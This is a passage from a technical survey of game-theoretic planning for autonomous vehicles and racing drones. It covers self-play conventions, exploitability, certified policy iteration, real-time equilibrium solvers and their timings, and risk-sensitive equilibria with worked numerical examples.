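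The car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When Sisask and colleagues hid the give-way line from the policy, the order changed in only one encounter. Copies of the policy had found a way to settle who goes first, but it was not the legal one. A human on the main road would expect to go first, and in more than half of these encounters the side-road car would have been expecting to go too. (Their training did not penalise crossing the line, because they wanted cars to stop there only when they had to yield.)

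Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how such private conventions affect collisions in human traffic. Their policy trained on 20 billion simulated steps, with a reward only for reaching its goal without a collision or leaving the road. When they put it among recorded human traffic in 10,000 new scenarios, it caused a collision in 2.1% of them. A second version, which also had to stay close to a network that imitated 30 minutes of human driving, caused a collision in 0.7%. More human data brought no clear further improvement.

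The recorded drivers do not react, so some of those collisions might not happen with real people. The two versions can still be compared because both faced the same traffic. Using human data also lowered the collision rate between copies of the policy from 1.0% to 0.2%, so unfamiliar conventions were not the only problem with the version that lacked this data.

The same effect is stronger in drone racing. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained four drones together, each with its own policy. The drones avoided one another almost perfectly because they settled on complementary racing lines. When each policy raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average.

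Training against a pool of opponents raised this to about 90%. The pool held earlier versions of the policy, drones trained alone and drones trained together. In real races with three of these drones and a five-time Swiss champion, the drones completed 92% of the distance on average and the human 58%. The policy still depended on familiar conditions, and completion fell to 56% in simulation with eight drones, twice the number in training.

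*DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-driven traffic, and found no consistent advantage for self-play across six evaluations. This may be because such traffic gives a policy little chance to show that it can negotiate.

The main results from GigaFlow, Tartu, the human-data study and the drone races report collisions, progress and finishing times against particular opponents. None includes a best response trained against the frozen policy, so the exploitability of these policies is unknown. A driver might do much better against them by barging in and relying on everyone else to brake. Testing this would probably not take unusual resources, since training one new car against frozen traffic is an ordinary reinforcement-learning run.

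### Policy iteration with a convergence certificate

Learning methods have proven guarantees for a narrow class of games. *Policy iteration* alternates between computing each player's loss under the current policies and using those losses to improve the policies.

The scalar game from the section on Pontryagin's principle illustrates this process. Each player uses u = −p·x, and its loss starting from x = 1 is (1 + p²)/(4p). The improvement step sets the new p equal to this loss. Starting from p = 1, the iteration gives 0.5, 0.625, 0.556, 0.589 and 0.572, approaching the feedback equilibrium of 0.577. The error changes sign and roughly halves at each step.

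Policy iteration in linear-quadratic problems with a single decision maker lowers the loss at every round, which guarantees convergence. In a game, one player's improvement can raise another's loss, so this convergence argument fails. A game may also have several equilibria or none.

In *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues (2026) update one player's policy at a time. They prove that every update keeps the system stable and give conditions under which the iteration converges when started close to an equilibrium. With three or more players, the order of the updates can determine whether it converges to a given equilibrium. The method requires the full equations of motion.

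Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games*, published in November, update all players at once and allow sudden random shocks to the state, such as a machine breaking down. (These jumps have nothing to do with the jump in value at the edge of a collision zone.) They provide a *certificate*, a set of checks on a starting policy and on all policies within some radius of it:

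- Every policy in this region keeps the system stable.
- The improvement step has a unique solution throughout the region.
- One iteration brings any two policies in the region closer together, by at least a factor q below 1.
- The first iteration moves the starting policy by no more than (1 − q) times the radius.

If all four hold, the iteration never leaves the region and converges to the only equilibrium in it. The designer doesn't need to know in advance that this equilibrium exists or where it is.

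The checks are much stricter than convergence requires. In the scalar game, the iteration converges from p = 0.6, which is within 4% of the equilibrium, but no radius passes the checks there. The checks pass from p = 0.58. Wang and colleagues saw the same in their two-player example with two state variables. Their starting policy failed the checks because a small change in it could grow about fivefold in one iteration, yet the method converged in 15 updates. The certificate held from the third update on.

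The second algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which learns the loss of each combination of state and controls directly from data. It needs no equations of motion and reuses one batch of recorded motion for every update. While the data is collected, the players must add random probing signals to their controls so that the effect of the controls can be separated from that of the state. The convergence proof assumes exact averages over the random noise, so it does not bound the error from a finite batch. In the example, the learned control gains were close to those from the first algorithm.

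Like the bound by Varga and colleagues, these theorems cover only unconstrained linear-quadratic games that run forever, so they do not apply to the intersection game. The policies they cover are also linear in the state, so a car following one cannot switch from yielding to going when it moves ahead of the other.

### Compared with training on solved equilibria

| | Solved equilibria | Self-play | Certified policy iteration |
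| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion | A simulator | Linear; Q-learning can do without the equations |
| Data | 1,000 to 2,000 solved games | 20 billion to 1 trillion simulated steps | One batch of recorded motion for Q-learning |
| Players | Two | Up to 150 | Any number in theory, two in the example |
| Known about the result | Close to the solver's open-loop equilibria in the data | Collision rates against particular traffic | A feedback equilibrium, if the certificate holds |

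Self-play's clearest advantage is the number of road users it can handle. A solver that needs a separate first guess for every order in which the cars might pass could not cope with a busy junction. Self-play also needs no formula for how the vehicle moves, but the simulator still has to resemble the vehicle. Sisask and colleagues found that their policies made no meaningful progress in another simulator until the team randomly varied the strength of the steering and acceleration during training.

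The collision rates cannot be compared directly, because Zhang and colleagues tested five training methods but not reinforcement learning, and the self-play studies use road traffic with different losses, starting conditions and opponents. A fair test would run self-play on the intersection game with the same amount of computation.

The intersection is also small enough to measure exploitability almost exactly, meaning how much a driver could gain by departing from a learned equilibrium policy. Once car 2's policy is fixed, car 1 faces an ordinary control problem with four state variables, which a grid solver on a current graphics card could probably solve in well under a minute. The same calculation would work for the Arizona State networks, whose published tests measure collisions and errors relative to open-loop solutions. It would cover starts where those solutions are least reliable.

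## Meeting the time limit on board the vehicle

A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) travels 1.25 m between control updates at 20 Hz and 5 cm at 500 Hz. The Arizona State group argues for trained networks partly because of this difference. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared the 500 Hz rate of their value networks with 20 Hz for an online solver, which works out the game while the car is driving. In their 2025 paper on parametric values, they put the fastest online solvers at 60 Hz.

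### How fast is fast enough?

The problem is the delay in the car's reaction. The distance travelled between updates overstates it, because the car would cover most of that distance even if it reacted at once. Suppose the other car changes its plan just after an update, and this car then has to brake at its limit of 5 m/s². The last column shows how much further along the road this car is after 1 s than if it had braked at once.

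| Update rate | Distance between updates at 25 m/s | Distance lost to late braking after 1 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 Hz | 6.25 m | 1.09 m |
| 10 Hz | 2.50 m | 0.48 m |
| 20 Hz | 1.25 m | 0.24 m |
| 60 Hz | 0.42 m | 0.08 m |
| 500 Hz | 0.05 m | 0.01 m |

A car that has to come to a stop loses the whole distance in the middle column, but one that only has to reach the crossing a little later loses the distance in the last column. For the second car, going from 20 to 500 Hz gains 23 cm. A designer could gain the same margin by lengthening the collision zone by that much, which is less than a third of one step in player type.

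An online solver has a further delay. If solving takes the whole interval, each control is one interval out of date when it takes effect, so the reaction can be up to two intervals late. A network mostly avoids this delay. The intersection network has about 9,000 weights, and computing its value and slopes takes roughly 20,000 multiplications, or tens of microseconds on an ordinary processor. The 500 Hz claim is therefore plausible as far as speed is concerned.

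In the group's tests, the simulated cars with hidden preferences updated their controls every 0.05 s, and the cars in the co-state experiment every 0.03 s. The collision rates are therefore evidence about controllers running at 20 and 33 Hz. Running one network from the same 600 starts at 20 Hz and at 500 Hz would show whether the extra updates prevent any collisions.

### Approximating the game around a trajectory

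Games with linear motion and quadratic losses are easy to solve, because a single pass backwards through time gives every player's policy. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, replace a hard game with a series of these easy ones:

1. Guess a policy for every player and simulate the motion that results.
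2. Around this trajectory, approximate the equations of motion by linear ones and each player's loss by a quadratic.
3. Solve the approximate game. Each player's new policy is the old control, minus a set of gains times the deviation from the trajectory, minus a correction.
4. Apply only a small part of the correction, for example 1%.
5. Simulate again, and repeat until the trajectory stops changing.

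Step 4 is necessary because the approximations hold only near the trajectory. As with policy iteration, a falling loss is not enough to confirm that a step was good in a game, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues have not proved that the iteration converges.

In a test where three people changed places in a narrow hallway, the method converged from all but 6 of 500 random initial guesses. Nearly all the runs that converged settled into one of three patterns of who makes room for whom. In 5 runs, people came within 0.5 m of each other, although the losses penalised distances under 1 m. This can happen because the method penalises closeness but does not forbid it. The solution is an equilibrium of the last approximate game, and it may not be even a local equilibrium of the original game.

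For two cars and a pedestrian, with 14 state variables, one round took under 8 ms and a whole solution under 0.25 s on one core of a 2017 laptop. When a ground robot avoided two people, it started each solution from the previous one and needed less than 50 ms. This is probably the source of the 20 Hz figure, although the robot replanned only four times a second.

The car can still adjust its control between solutions, because the gains from step 3 cover every state variable, including the other car's position and speed. If the other car brakes unexpectedly, the controller can respond with a few multiplications and additions, which take almost no time. This works as long as the cars stay close to the planned trajectory.

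### Making the minimum distance a hard limit

Le Cleac'h and colleagues treat the minimum distance between vehicles as a constraint, so each car's permitted plans depend on the other car's plan. The solution is a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can lower its loss by switching to another plan that also respects the constraints. Their solver, ALGAMES, uses the *augmented Lagrangian* method. For each constraint, it adds to the loss a Lagrange multiplier times the violation and half a weight times the violation squared.

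1. Simulate all the cars without any control to get a first guess.
2. With prices and weights fixed, use Newton's method to find a point where every player's loss has zero slope and the equations of motion hold.
3. Raise the price of each violated constraint by its weight times the violation, then multiply all the weights by 10.
4. Repeat until every violation is below 0.001.

Suppose a car must brake at 1 m/s² or more to keep its distance, and its loss is the square of its braking. If the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and the penalty weight rises from 1 in the first round to 100 in the third, the three rounds give braking of 0.33, 0.89 and 0.998 m/s². A penalty alone, with a weight of 100, would give 0.98 m/s². The multiplier approaches 2, the rate at which the loss rises as the required braking increases. It has the same role as the jump size q in the co-state.

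Le Cleac'h and colleagues use the same Lagrange multiplier for all players who share a constraint, so requiring an extra metre of room worsens both cars' objectives equally. Like the Arizona State group's softened penalty, this determines how two cars divide the work of avoiding each other, which a sharp collision zone does not determine.

The table gives average solution times in milliseconds for a 5 s horizon, without a previous solution to start from.

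| Players | Ramp, ALGAMES | Ramp, iterative linear-quadratic | Intersection, ALGAMES | Intersection, iterative linear-quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 38 | 104 | 50 | 752 |
| 3 | 89 | 197 | 116 | 362 |
| 4 | 860 | 705 | 509 | 1,905 |

The iterative linear-quadratic solver took longer at the intersection with two players than with three because Le Cleac'h and colleagues had to raise its collision penalty tenfold to keep it within the limits. The work in one ALGAMES iteration grows with the cube of the number of players, so going from two players to four should multiply the time by 8. The measured time grew by a factor of 10 at the intersection and 23 on the ramp.

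When the solver replanned continually from its last solution, it averaged 69 updates a second on the ramp and 66 at the intersection, which is where the 60 Hz figure comes from. But the average update took 14 ms on the ramp, with a standard deviation of 72 ms, so a few updates must have taken far longer than the rest. For example, one update in 27 taking 0.38 s, with the others taking almost no time, would give the same mean and standard deviation. The slowest update matters more than the average for a safety-critical controller, because a car at 25 m/s covers nearly 10 m in 0.38 s.

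The solver also failed to converge in 5 of 1,000 ramp merges with slightly varied starting conditions. The usual cause was the first guess, which ignores the constraints and can have the car behind drive straight through the car in front. A vehicle that relies on such a solver needs a fallback for when it gets no plan.

### Checking that the solution is really optimal

Newton's method looks for points where the slopes are zero, and not all of those points are optimal. For example, a car may have stopped directly behind a broken-down van on a wide road. Moving a few centimetres to either side gains it almost nothing, so the zero-slope conditions hold, even though steering round the van would be better.

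Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, added a test for this. For each car, the solver builds a matrix

K = [ H  Aᵀ ; A  0 ],

where H holds the curvature of the car's loss, including the constraint terms, and A holds the slopes of the constraints that currently bind. If the car has d decision variables and t binding constraints, K must have exactly d positive and t negative eigenvalues. The solver can read off their signs by factorising K, without computing the eigenvalues themselves.

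For example, the loss x² − y² falls as y moves away from zero. If a constraint fixes y = 0, K has two positive eigenvalues and one negative one, and the point passes. If the constraint fixes x = 0 instead, K has one positive and two negative eigenvalues, and the point fails because y is still free to move.

When a car fails the test during the search, the solver adds the same amount to the curvature in every direction. It chooses nearly the smallest amount that makes the counts right, because a larger amount would shorten the steps and slow the search. The change also drives the search away from false solutions. If the curvature is −1 and the solver adds 1.5, for example, a small deviation from the false solution triples at every step.

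Zhang and Tsiotras prove this only when the players affect each other weakly, but two cars in a near miss affect each other strongly. Their proof of fast convergence near an equilibrium has a similar gap. It assumes that the combined matrix has an inverse, but they include the distance limit between two cars in both cars' conditions, so the matrix has two identical rows and no inverse. The proof therefore does not strictly cover two cars at their minimum distance, although the solver worked in simulation.

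In merging games with two to eight cars, the solver often reached a solution that failed the test when it started from a single initial guess, and it failed more often without the correction. With up to ten random initial guesses, it found a solution that passed in every game with two to seven cars and in 98% of games with eight. The test is local, so it cannot detect when a car that yields would have done better by going first.

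### Solution times in 2026

The new solver was faster than ALGAMES and the iterative linear-quadratic method for every number of cars from two to eight, running on one core of a 4.2 GHz desktop processor (an Intel i7-7700K). The 60 Hz ceiling in the 2025 paper was therefore a limit of one older solver. But even the fastest solvers slow down quickly as cars are added.

| Solver | Players | Time for one solution |
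| --- | --- | --- |
| RD3G, an earlier solver by Zhang and Tsiotras | 2 model racing cars | about 34 ms (29 Hz) |
| Inertia-corrected Newton method | 4 model racing cars | typically under 130 ms |
| Particle-swarm search | 2 road users with 160 candidate strategies each | under 50 ms |
| Driver simulation | 2, 3 and 4 vehicles | 1.9, 5.2 and 10.4 s |

In the four-car races, separate controllers ran 100 times a second to keep each car on its planned path. With this common arrangement, the planner's rate limits only how soon a car responds to the others, not how steadily it follows its own plan.

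*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a particle-swarm search that samples pairs of candidate strategies. The search needs no gradients, but the equilibrium it finds can only be as good as the candidates it samples.

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) uses unoptimised code and takes a median of 2.1 s to solve an encounter, a quarter of the encounter's length. That is faster than real time for a simulator but far too slow for a car that has to replan. Unlike most solver papers, the study also checks whether a driver could do better by changing its own plan alone. In 93–94% of cases, a driver could not lower its loss by more than 1% this way, compared with 58–60% when each vehicle planned independently.

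Adding players remains the main difficulty. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, write that controlling more than four agents in a dynamic task "remains elusive". *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) criticizes ALGAMES for the same reason, since planning for several possible intentions of another driver makes the game larger.

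### A learned value at the end of a short plan

Planning over 1 s takes much less computation than planning over a whole encounter, but a short plan doesn't account for what happens afterwards. In *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2024) account for it with a network trained on solved games, a method they call *implicit game-theoretic model predictive control*.

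One method solves the game from random starts before the car drives and records one number for each solution. In a race, the number is a car's final lead over its opponent. At an intersection, it is the two cars' combined progress. If the solver finds no safe solution from a start, that start gets a low number. A small network then learns to predict the number from the cars' states.

On board, each car repeats these steps every 0.1 s:

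1. Obtain a forecast of the other car's path for the next second.
2. Choose ten controls that keep the car close to its reference path without much effort, and that end in a state to which the network gives a high score.
3. Reject any plan that comes closer to the forecast path than the minimum distance.
4. Apply the first control.

If the forecast is right, a network error can therefore make the car choose a worse plan, but not one that breaks the distance limit. A value network that controls the car alone does not have this protection.

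Kim and colleagues compared the network with a simple progress score. In 100 simulated races, a car using the simple score lost every time to a car that was 10% slower but used the network. When the faster car used the network and the slower car used the simple score, the faster car won every race, by 8.1 car lengths on average. When both cars used the simple score, the faster car won only about half the races.

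They also tested eight kinds of encounter at an intersection, with 100 runs each. In 97–100% of runs with the network, the planners always had a safe plan, and the cars never blocked each other. With the simple score, that share ranged from 0 to 95%, and in one kind of encounter the cars blocked each other in every run. In a typical failure, both cars advanced until no safe plan remained, braked as hard as they could, and stopped facing each other.

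The intersection test was easier than the Arizona State game in two important ways. Both cars were maximising the same total, so their goals did not conflict. They also sent each other their planned paths without delay, which made the forecasts exact. An unfamiliar driver would not have the same goal or send a planned path. Each kind of encounter also needed its own network and about 2,000 solved games.

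Solutions took 0.061 to 0.10 s on average, up to about 60% longer than with the simple score. Kim and colleagues count 10 Hz or more as real time, which allows 0.1 s per solution, so the slowest encounters took the whole interval on average. The cars drove at no more than 5 m/s; at 25 m/s, a car would travel 2.5 m in that interval. Kim and colleagues suggest that a faster optimiser would help.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different combination in 2023, with a value network supplying the first guess for an online linear-quadratic solver with cautious distance limits. This could shorten the search and avoid the poor guesses that made ALGAMES fail, but they left it to future work.

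### When holding a control is costly

Late updates do the most harm where the best action switches. Braun and colleagues measured this effect in the pursuit game described earlier, in which the evader wants a short game and the pursuer a long one. The table gives their results for all four combinations of the players' control-update intervals.

| Evader's interval | Pursuer's interval | Length of the game |
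| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.444 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.441 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.228 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.309 |

The path in this test starts on a *dispersal surface*, a line from which two routes are equally good. There the evader exploits the slow pursuer's delay, which shortens the game by 6%. Later the path runs along a *universal surface*, a line that the best routes join from both sides. The slow evader overshoots this line and zigzags across it, but this changes the game's length by less than 0.1%.

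At the intersection, the line where the cars are level is also a dispersal surface. The players there want to avoid a crash and do not try to exploit each other's delay, so the 6% does not apply. With a late update, however, both cars may act on the same choice for longer before either notices. An interval of 0.2 is also 6% of the pursuit game's length, or 0.17 s in a 3 s encounter. A 20 Hz controller updates more than three times as often.

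Faster updates do not remove the line where the policy switches between braking and accelerating. Braun and colleagues warn that noise near such a line can make a controller flip between the two actions. At 500 Hz, a car could alternate between them every 2 ms and end up holding its speed. A designer could prevent this by making the car keep its choice until there is clear evidence against it, which matters more at that point than a higher update rate.

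### Five ways to compute a control

The times below come from different machines and different games, so only large differences are meaningful. The grid time is the estimate given earlier for the intersection on a current graphics card.

| Method | Work before driving | Time on board | Largest case | Collision limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, stored as a table | About 10 s per player | Table lookup, under 2 ms | 4 state variables, or 6 on a very coarse grid | Penalty, accurate to about one grid cell |
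| Boundary value problem for each start | None | 5 to 30 s | 12 state variables | Softened penalty |
| Local game solver | None | About 15 to 130 ms when replanning, up to 2 s from scratch | 32 state variables (eight cars) | Enforced in the plan, but only penalised by iterative linear-quadratic games |
| Model predictive control with a learned final cost | About 2,000 solved games for each kind of encounter | 61 to 100 ms | Two cars | Enforced against the other car's forecast path |
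| Value network alone | 3 to 12 hours per game | 2 ms or less | 12 state variables | Learned as a penalty, not enforced |

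## What risk-sensitive means and how it changes the equilibrium

In their 2025 paper on the equilibrial Hamiltonian, Zhang and colleagues call the interaction in the Arizona State games "risk-sensitive". They mean that the collision penalty of 10,000 per second is far larger than every other loss, so the equilibrium value changes abruptly near a crash. The cars move exactly as their controls dictate, however, so no player has to weigh a small chance of a crash against a guaranteed delay.

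In control theory, a *risk-sensitive* player considers the spread of its random losses as well as their average. A certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 have the same average, but a risk-averse player prefers the certain loss. The equilibrium between risk-sensitive players can differ from the deterministic one, and a different player may even go first.

### Two measures of risk

Let J be a player's random total loss and E the average over outcomes. The *entropic risk* of J is

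(1/θ) log E exp(θJ).

The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight. A positive θ describes a risk-averse player and a negative θ a risk-seeking one. The Arizona State papers also use θ for the player type, which has nothing to do with randomness. *A Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Stackelberg Differential Game with Poisson Jumps* (2026) shows that, for small θ, entropic risk is about the mean plus θ/2 times the variance.

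*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes, for example the worst 5%.

Suppose the loss J is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0.05, the average of exp(θJ) is 0.99 + 0.01·e⁵ = 2.47. Its logarithm is 0.906, and dividing by θ gives a risk-sensitive value of 18.1. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% chance of losing 100 and a 4% chance of losing nothing, so their average, the CVaR, is 20.

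| Measure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.001 | 1.05 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 | 18.1 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 54.0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 100 |

The variance is 99, so the small-θ formula gives 1.05 at θ = 0.001, which is right, but 3.5 at θ = 0.05, which is far too low. The formula is accurate only when θ times the loss is small, so a designer has to choose θ to suit the size of the losses. At the intersection, where a tenth of a second of overlap adds 1,000, a player with θ = 0.05 would treat a one-in-a-million chance of that overlap as a loss of 724. A player with θ = 0.005 would treat it as a loss of 0.03. The examples below use θ = 0.005 for this reason.

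CVaR does not have this problem, because changing the units of loss just rescales it. But it depends only on the tail, so a player who considers just the worst 5% of encounters doesn't care whether the other 95% are quick or slow.

### An imagined adversary

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, found that the best controllers for exponential losses are the same as those from deterministic differential games. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, use an identity that explains the link:

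(1/θ) log E exp(θJ) = max over altered probabilities of [average of J − D/θ].

D is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far the altered probabilities are from the original ones. A risk-averse player behaves as though an adversary could change the probabilities, subject to a penalty. In the example, the adversary raises the chance of losing 100 from 1% to 60%. This raises the average loss to 60.0, and subtracting the penalty of 41.9 gives the entropic risk of 18.1.

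CVaR also has an adversary, but with a different constraint. For CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes, the adversary can multiply any outcome's probability by up to 20 without penalty, so it raises the 1% probability to 20%.

The identity also guarantees that, even if the model is wrong, the real average loss is at most the entropic risk plus D/θ. If the real chance of losing 100 is 3%, the bound is 18.4 and the actual average is 3, so the guarantee holds but is loose. Dupuis and colleagues point out that when noise acts continuously, the guarantee covers errors in the average motion but not in the strength of the noise, which matters for vehicles.

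### The equations with noise and risk

Suppose random jolts disturb each car's speed, so that its variance grows by σ² per second. Player 1's Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation gains two terms:

−∂V₁/∂t = min over u₁ of [l₁ + ∇V₁·f] + ½σ²(∂²V₁/∂v₁² + ∂²V₁/∂v₂²) + ½θσ²[(∂V₁/∂v₁)² + (∂V₁/∂v₂)²].

The second-derivative terms average the value over the jolts, which smooths its edges. The squared-slope terms come from the adversary, which pushes both cars' speeds in whichever direction hurts player 1. In *Risk-Sensitive Mean-Field Games*, Tembine, Zhu and Başar (2014) found a similar extra quadratic term in games with very many players.

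For the car that has cleared the crossing, the value with s seconds left is now (v − 18)²/(1 + (1 − 2θσ²)s), plus a constant for the noise. If jolts change the speed by about 0.5 m/s over a second, σ² = 0.25. At 20 m/s with 1 s left, a risk-neutral car then brakes at 1 m/s², and a car with θ = 1 brakes at 1.33 m/s². At θ = 4 the value becomes infinite, so the problem has no solution. *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization* (Jang, 2026) describes the same breakdown when either the noise or θ is too large.

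With θ = 0.005, the car brakes at 1.00 m/s² in ordinary driving, as a risk-neutral car would. Near the crossing, where an extra 1 m/s can raise the value by 1,000, the same adversary pushes at 1.25 m/s², a quarter of the braking limit. A θ that suits the collision penalty therefore leaves ordinary driving almost unchanged and affects mainly close calls.

Jacobson also found that the best controller depends on the strength of the noise, unlike the best risk-neutral controller in linear-quadratic problems. Jang proves an exception for random noise that a controller adds to its own control, for example to explore. This noise does not change the best feedback rule as long as the loss counts the noisy control.

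In a two-player game, each player has its own θ and its own adversary. The two adversaries may push the same car in opposite directions, so the players can plan around contradictory beliefs.

A zero-sum game stops being zero-sum when its players are risk-sensitive. Suppose two players bet 10 on a coin toss. Each has an average loss of zero, but with θ = 0.05 each has an entropic risk of 2.4, so both would rather not play. *Zero-Sum Games for piecewise deterministic Markov decision processes* (2024) concludes that strictly competitive games with risk-sensitive losses have to be studied through Nash equilibria. The standard theory of zero-sum games does not apply directly because it uses one value function to describe both players.

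For general-sum games, *Zero-sum stochastic differential game with risk-sensitive cost* (Biswas and Saha, 2017) traces the subject from Jacobson and Whittle to Başar, who proved that equilibria exist over a finite horizon. Başar's *Nash equilibria of risk-sensitive nonlinear stochastic differential games* (1999) calls them generally difficult to compute directly. It starts from special parameter values at which the game splits into separate control problems, and studies how the equilibrium changes as the parameters move away from those values. Duncan gives explicit equilibrium strategies for games with linear motion and exponential-quadratic payoffs, without solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations.

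For two players with separate risk parameters, *Universal existence and generic uniqueness for quadratic BSDE systems* (2026) gives an exact condition under which an equilibrium exists for all bounded payoffs at the end of the game. The players may be risk-averse or risk-seeking.

### When both drivers are cautious

In the go-or-yield game, a car loses 0 if it goes while the other yields, 10 if it yields, and 1,000 if both go. If neither driver makes mistakes, risk aversion doesn't change the two equilibria in which one car goes first, because their outcomes are certain.

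Now suppose that once in 1,000 encounters, a driver who means to yield fails to notice the other car and goes. The table gives car 1's loss when car 2 means to yield. Car 1 accounts for car 2's lapses but not its own.

| How car 1 measures loss | Car 1 goes | Car 1 yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | 10 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.005 | 27.5 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 | 10 |

When the other car is supposed to yield but may lapse, a risk-neutral car goes and a risk-averse car yields. If both cars are risk-averse, the only equilibrium is therefore for both to yield, which leaves them waiting at the crossing and raises the total loss from about 12 to 20. A crash then requires both drivers to lapse, so crashes fall from one in 1,000 encounters to one in a million.

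If one driver is risk-averse, the other is risk-neutral, and each knows the other's attitude, the only equilibrium is for the risk-neutral driver to go first. A risk-neutral driver who mistakes a risk-averse driver for a risk-neutral one may yield, and then neither moves. The opposite mistake is worse, because a risk-neutral driver who takes the other for risk-averse will go, and if the other also goes, they crash.

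*Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022) describes the first of these failures, a deadlock that arises when a planner treats a cautious driver as risk-neutral. To prevent it, the paper proposes estimating each driver's entropic risk parameter from behavior such as how often they speed or overtake, and giving the estimates to a game-theoretic planner.

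Risk aversion has a counterintuitive effect on the equilibrium in which both cars choose at random. Each car's probability of going has to leave the other car indifferent between going and yielding. Without lapses, two risk-neutral cars each go 1% of the time. If car 1 becomes risk-averse, its own probability stays at 1%, but car 2's falls to 0.035%, so the risk-averse car goes about 29 times as often as the risk-neutral one.

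Differences in risk attitude also cause problems during training. *Taming Equilibrium Bias In Risk-sensitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* finds that the usual measure of learning progress favours the most risk-sensitive players and neglects the others, and proposes a measure that balances them. The Arizona State rule of keeping the equilibrium with the lowest total loss could have a similar bias if its losses were entropic risks, because the same gamble would have a larger entropic risk for the more risk-averse player.

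### Risk-aware planners for driving

*Game-theoretic planning for risk-aware interactive agents* (Wang, Mehr and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner in which every driver minimises an entropic risk. It works like the iterative linear-quadratic solver described earlier, except that the backward pass accounts for the noise and each driver's θ.

In simulated merges and roundabouts, this planner was faster and safer than versions that left out either risk or the game. Two risk-averse cars kept more distance from each other, and when one car was more risk-averse than the other, it yielded, as in the go-or-yield game. The team developed the planner at Stanford, which lists it as a proof of concept.

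The planner needs to know the other drivers' attitudes to risk. In a patent on the planner, also titled *Game-theoretic planning for risk-aware interactive agents* (2023), the vehicles exchange their risk sensitivities by radio. The car then chooses a gap to merge into and a padding distance that depends on everyone's sensitivity. This could work for vehicles with the same software, but human drivers don't send such messages, and a selfish vehicle would gain by overstating its tolerance for risk.

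### Noise that makes a game easier to solve

Random motion can also simplify the mathematics. Tomar and Tanaka (2026), in *Linearly Solvable Continuous-Time General-Sum Stochastic Differential Games*, give a class of noisy games whose coupled nonlinear equations turn into separate linear ones. A computer can then find the equilibrium without a grid:

1. Simulate many random trajectories in which each player follows a fixed baseline policy.
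2. Add up the loss S along each trajectory, including a share of the other players' losses.
3. Give each trajectory the weight e^(−S), so that trajectories with a low loss count most.
4. Steer in the direction of the weighted average of the random pushes at the start of the trajectories.

The players minimise an average loss, so they are not risk-seeking, even though the formula resembles entropic risk with a negative θ. The exponential appears because each player is penalised for changing the odds in its own favour. In the earlier example, an exponent of −0.05 would correspond to cutting the chance of losing 100 from 1% to 0.007%, for a total loss of 0.2 including the penalty.

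The test that Tomar and Tanaka call a collision-avoidance scenario contains no vehicles. Two teams start at the same point on a line, and their targets move apart. One parameter determines whether a player's loss rises or falls when its team overlaps with the other. When the parameter is 0.6, the teams spread further apart than their targets require. At 0 they ignore each other, and at −0.6 they stay closer together.

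The penalty applies to overlap between the teams' probability distributions, so two individual vehicles can still collide when their distributions barely overlap. The method also requires a player's effort to have a specific form that matches the noise. The collision loss at the intersection depends on both cars' positions at the same moment, but Tomar and Tanaka's losses have no such term.

### Cautious and imprecise players

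Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even for two players who each choose once from a list of actions. It is easy when the lists are short, but can become infeasible as they get longer. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) shows that an equilibrium can be easier to compute when the players are both risk-averse and imprecise in their choices.

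In Mazumdar and colleagues' model, a player is averse to the randomness in the others' choices but not in its own. An equilibrium always exists under this assumption, but may not if players are averse to all randomness. Huang, Hai and Haskell (2019), in *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences*, had shown that equilibria exist when players are averse to both random motion and the others' random choices. Because an equilibrium can exist and still be hard to find, Mazumdar and colleagues also assume that players choose imprecisely, taking better actions more often but not always.

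They treat each player's imagined adversary as an extra player, which turns a two-player game into a four-player one. If the players are risk-averse and imprecise enough, simple learning rules that each player can run separately reach an equilibrium on average. The condition does not depend on the payoffs. For entropic risk and one standard form of imprecision with strength ε (a penalty of −ε times the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities), it works out as

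θ₁ε₁ · θ₂ε₂ ≥ 1.

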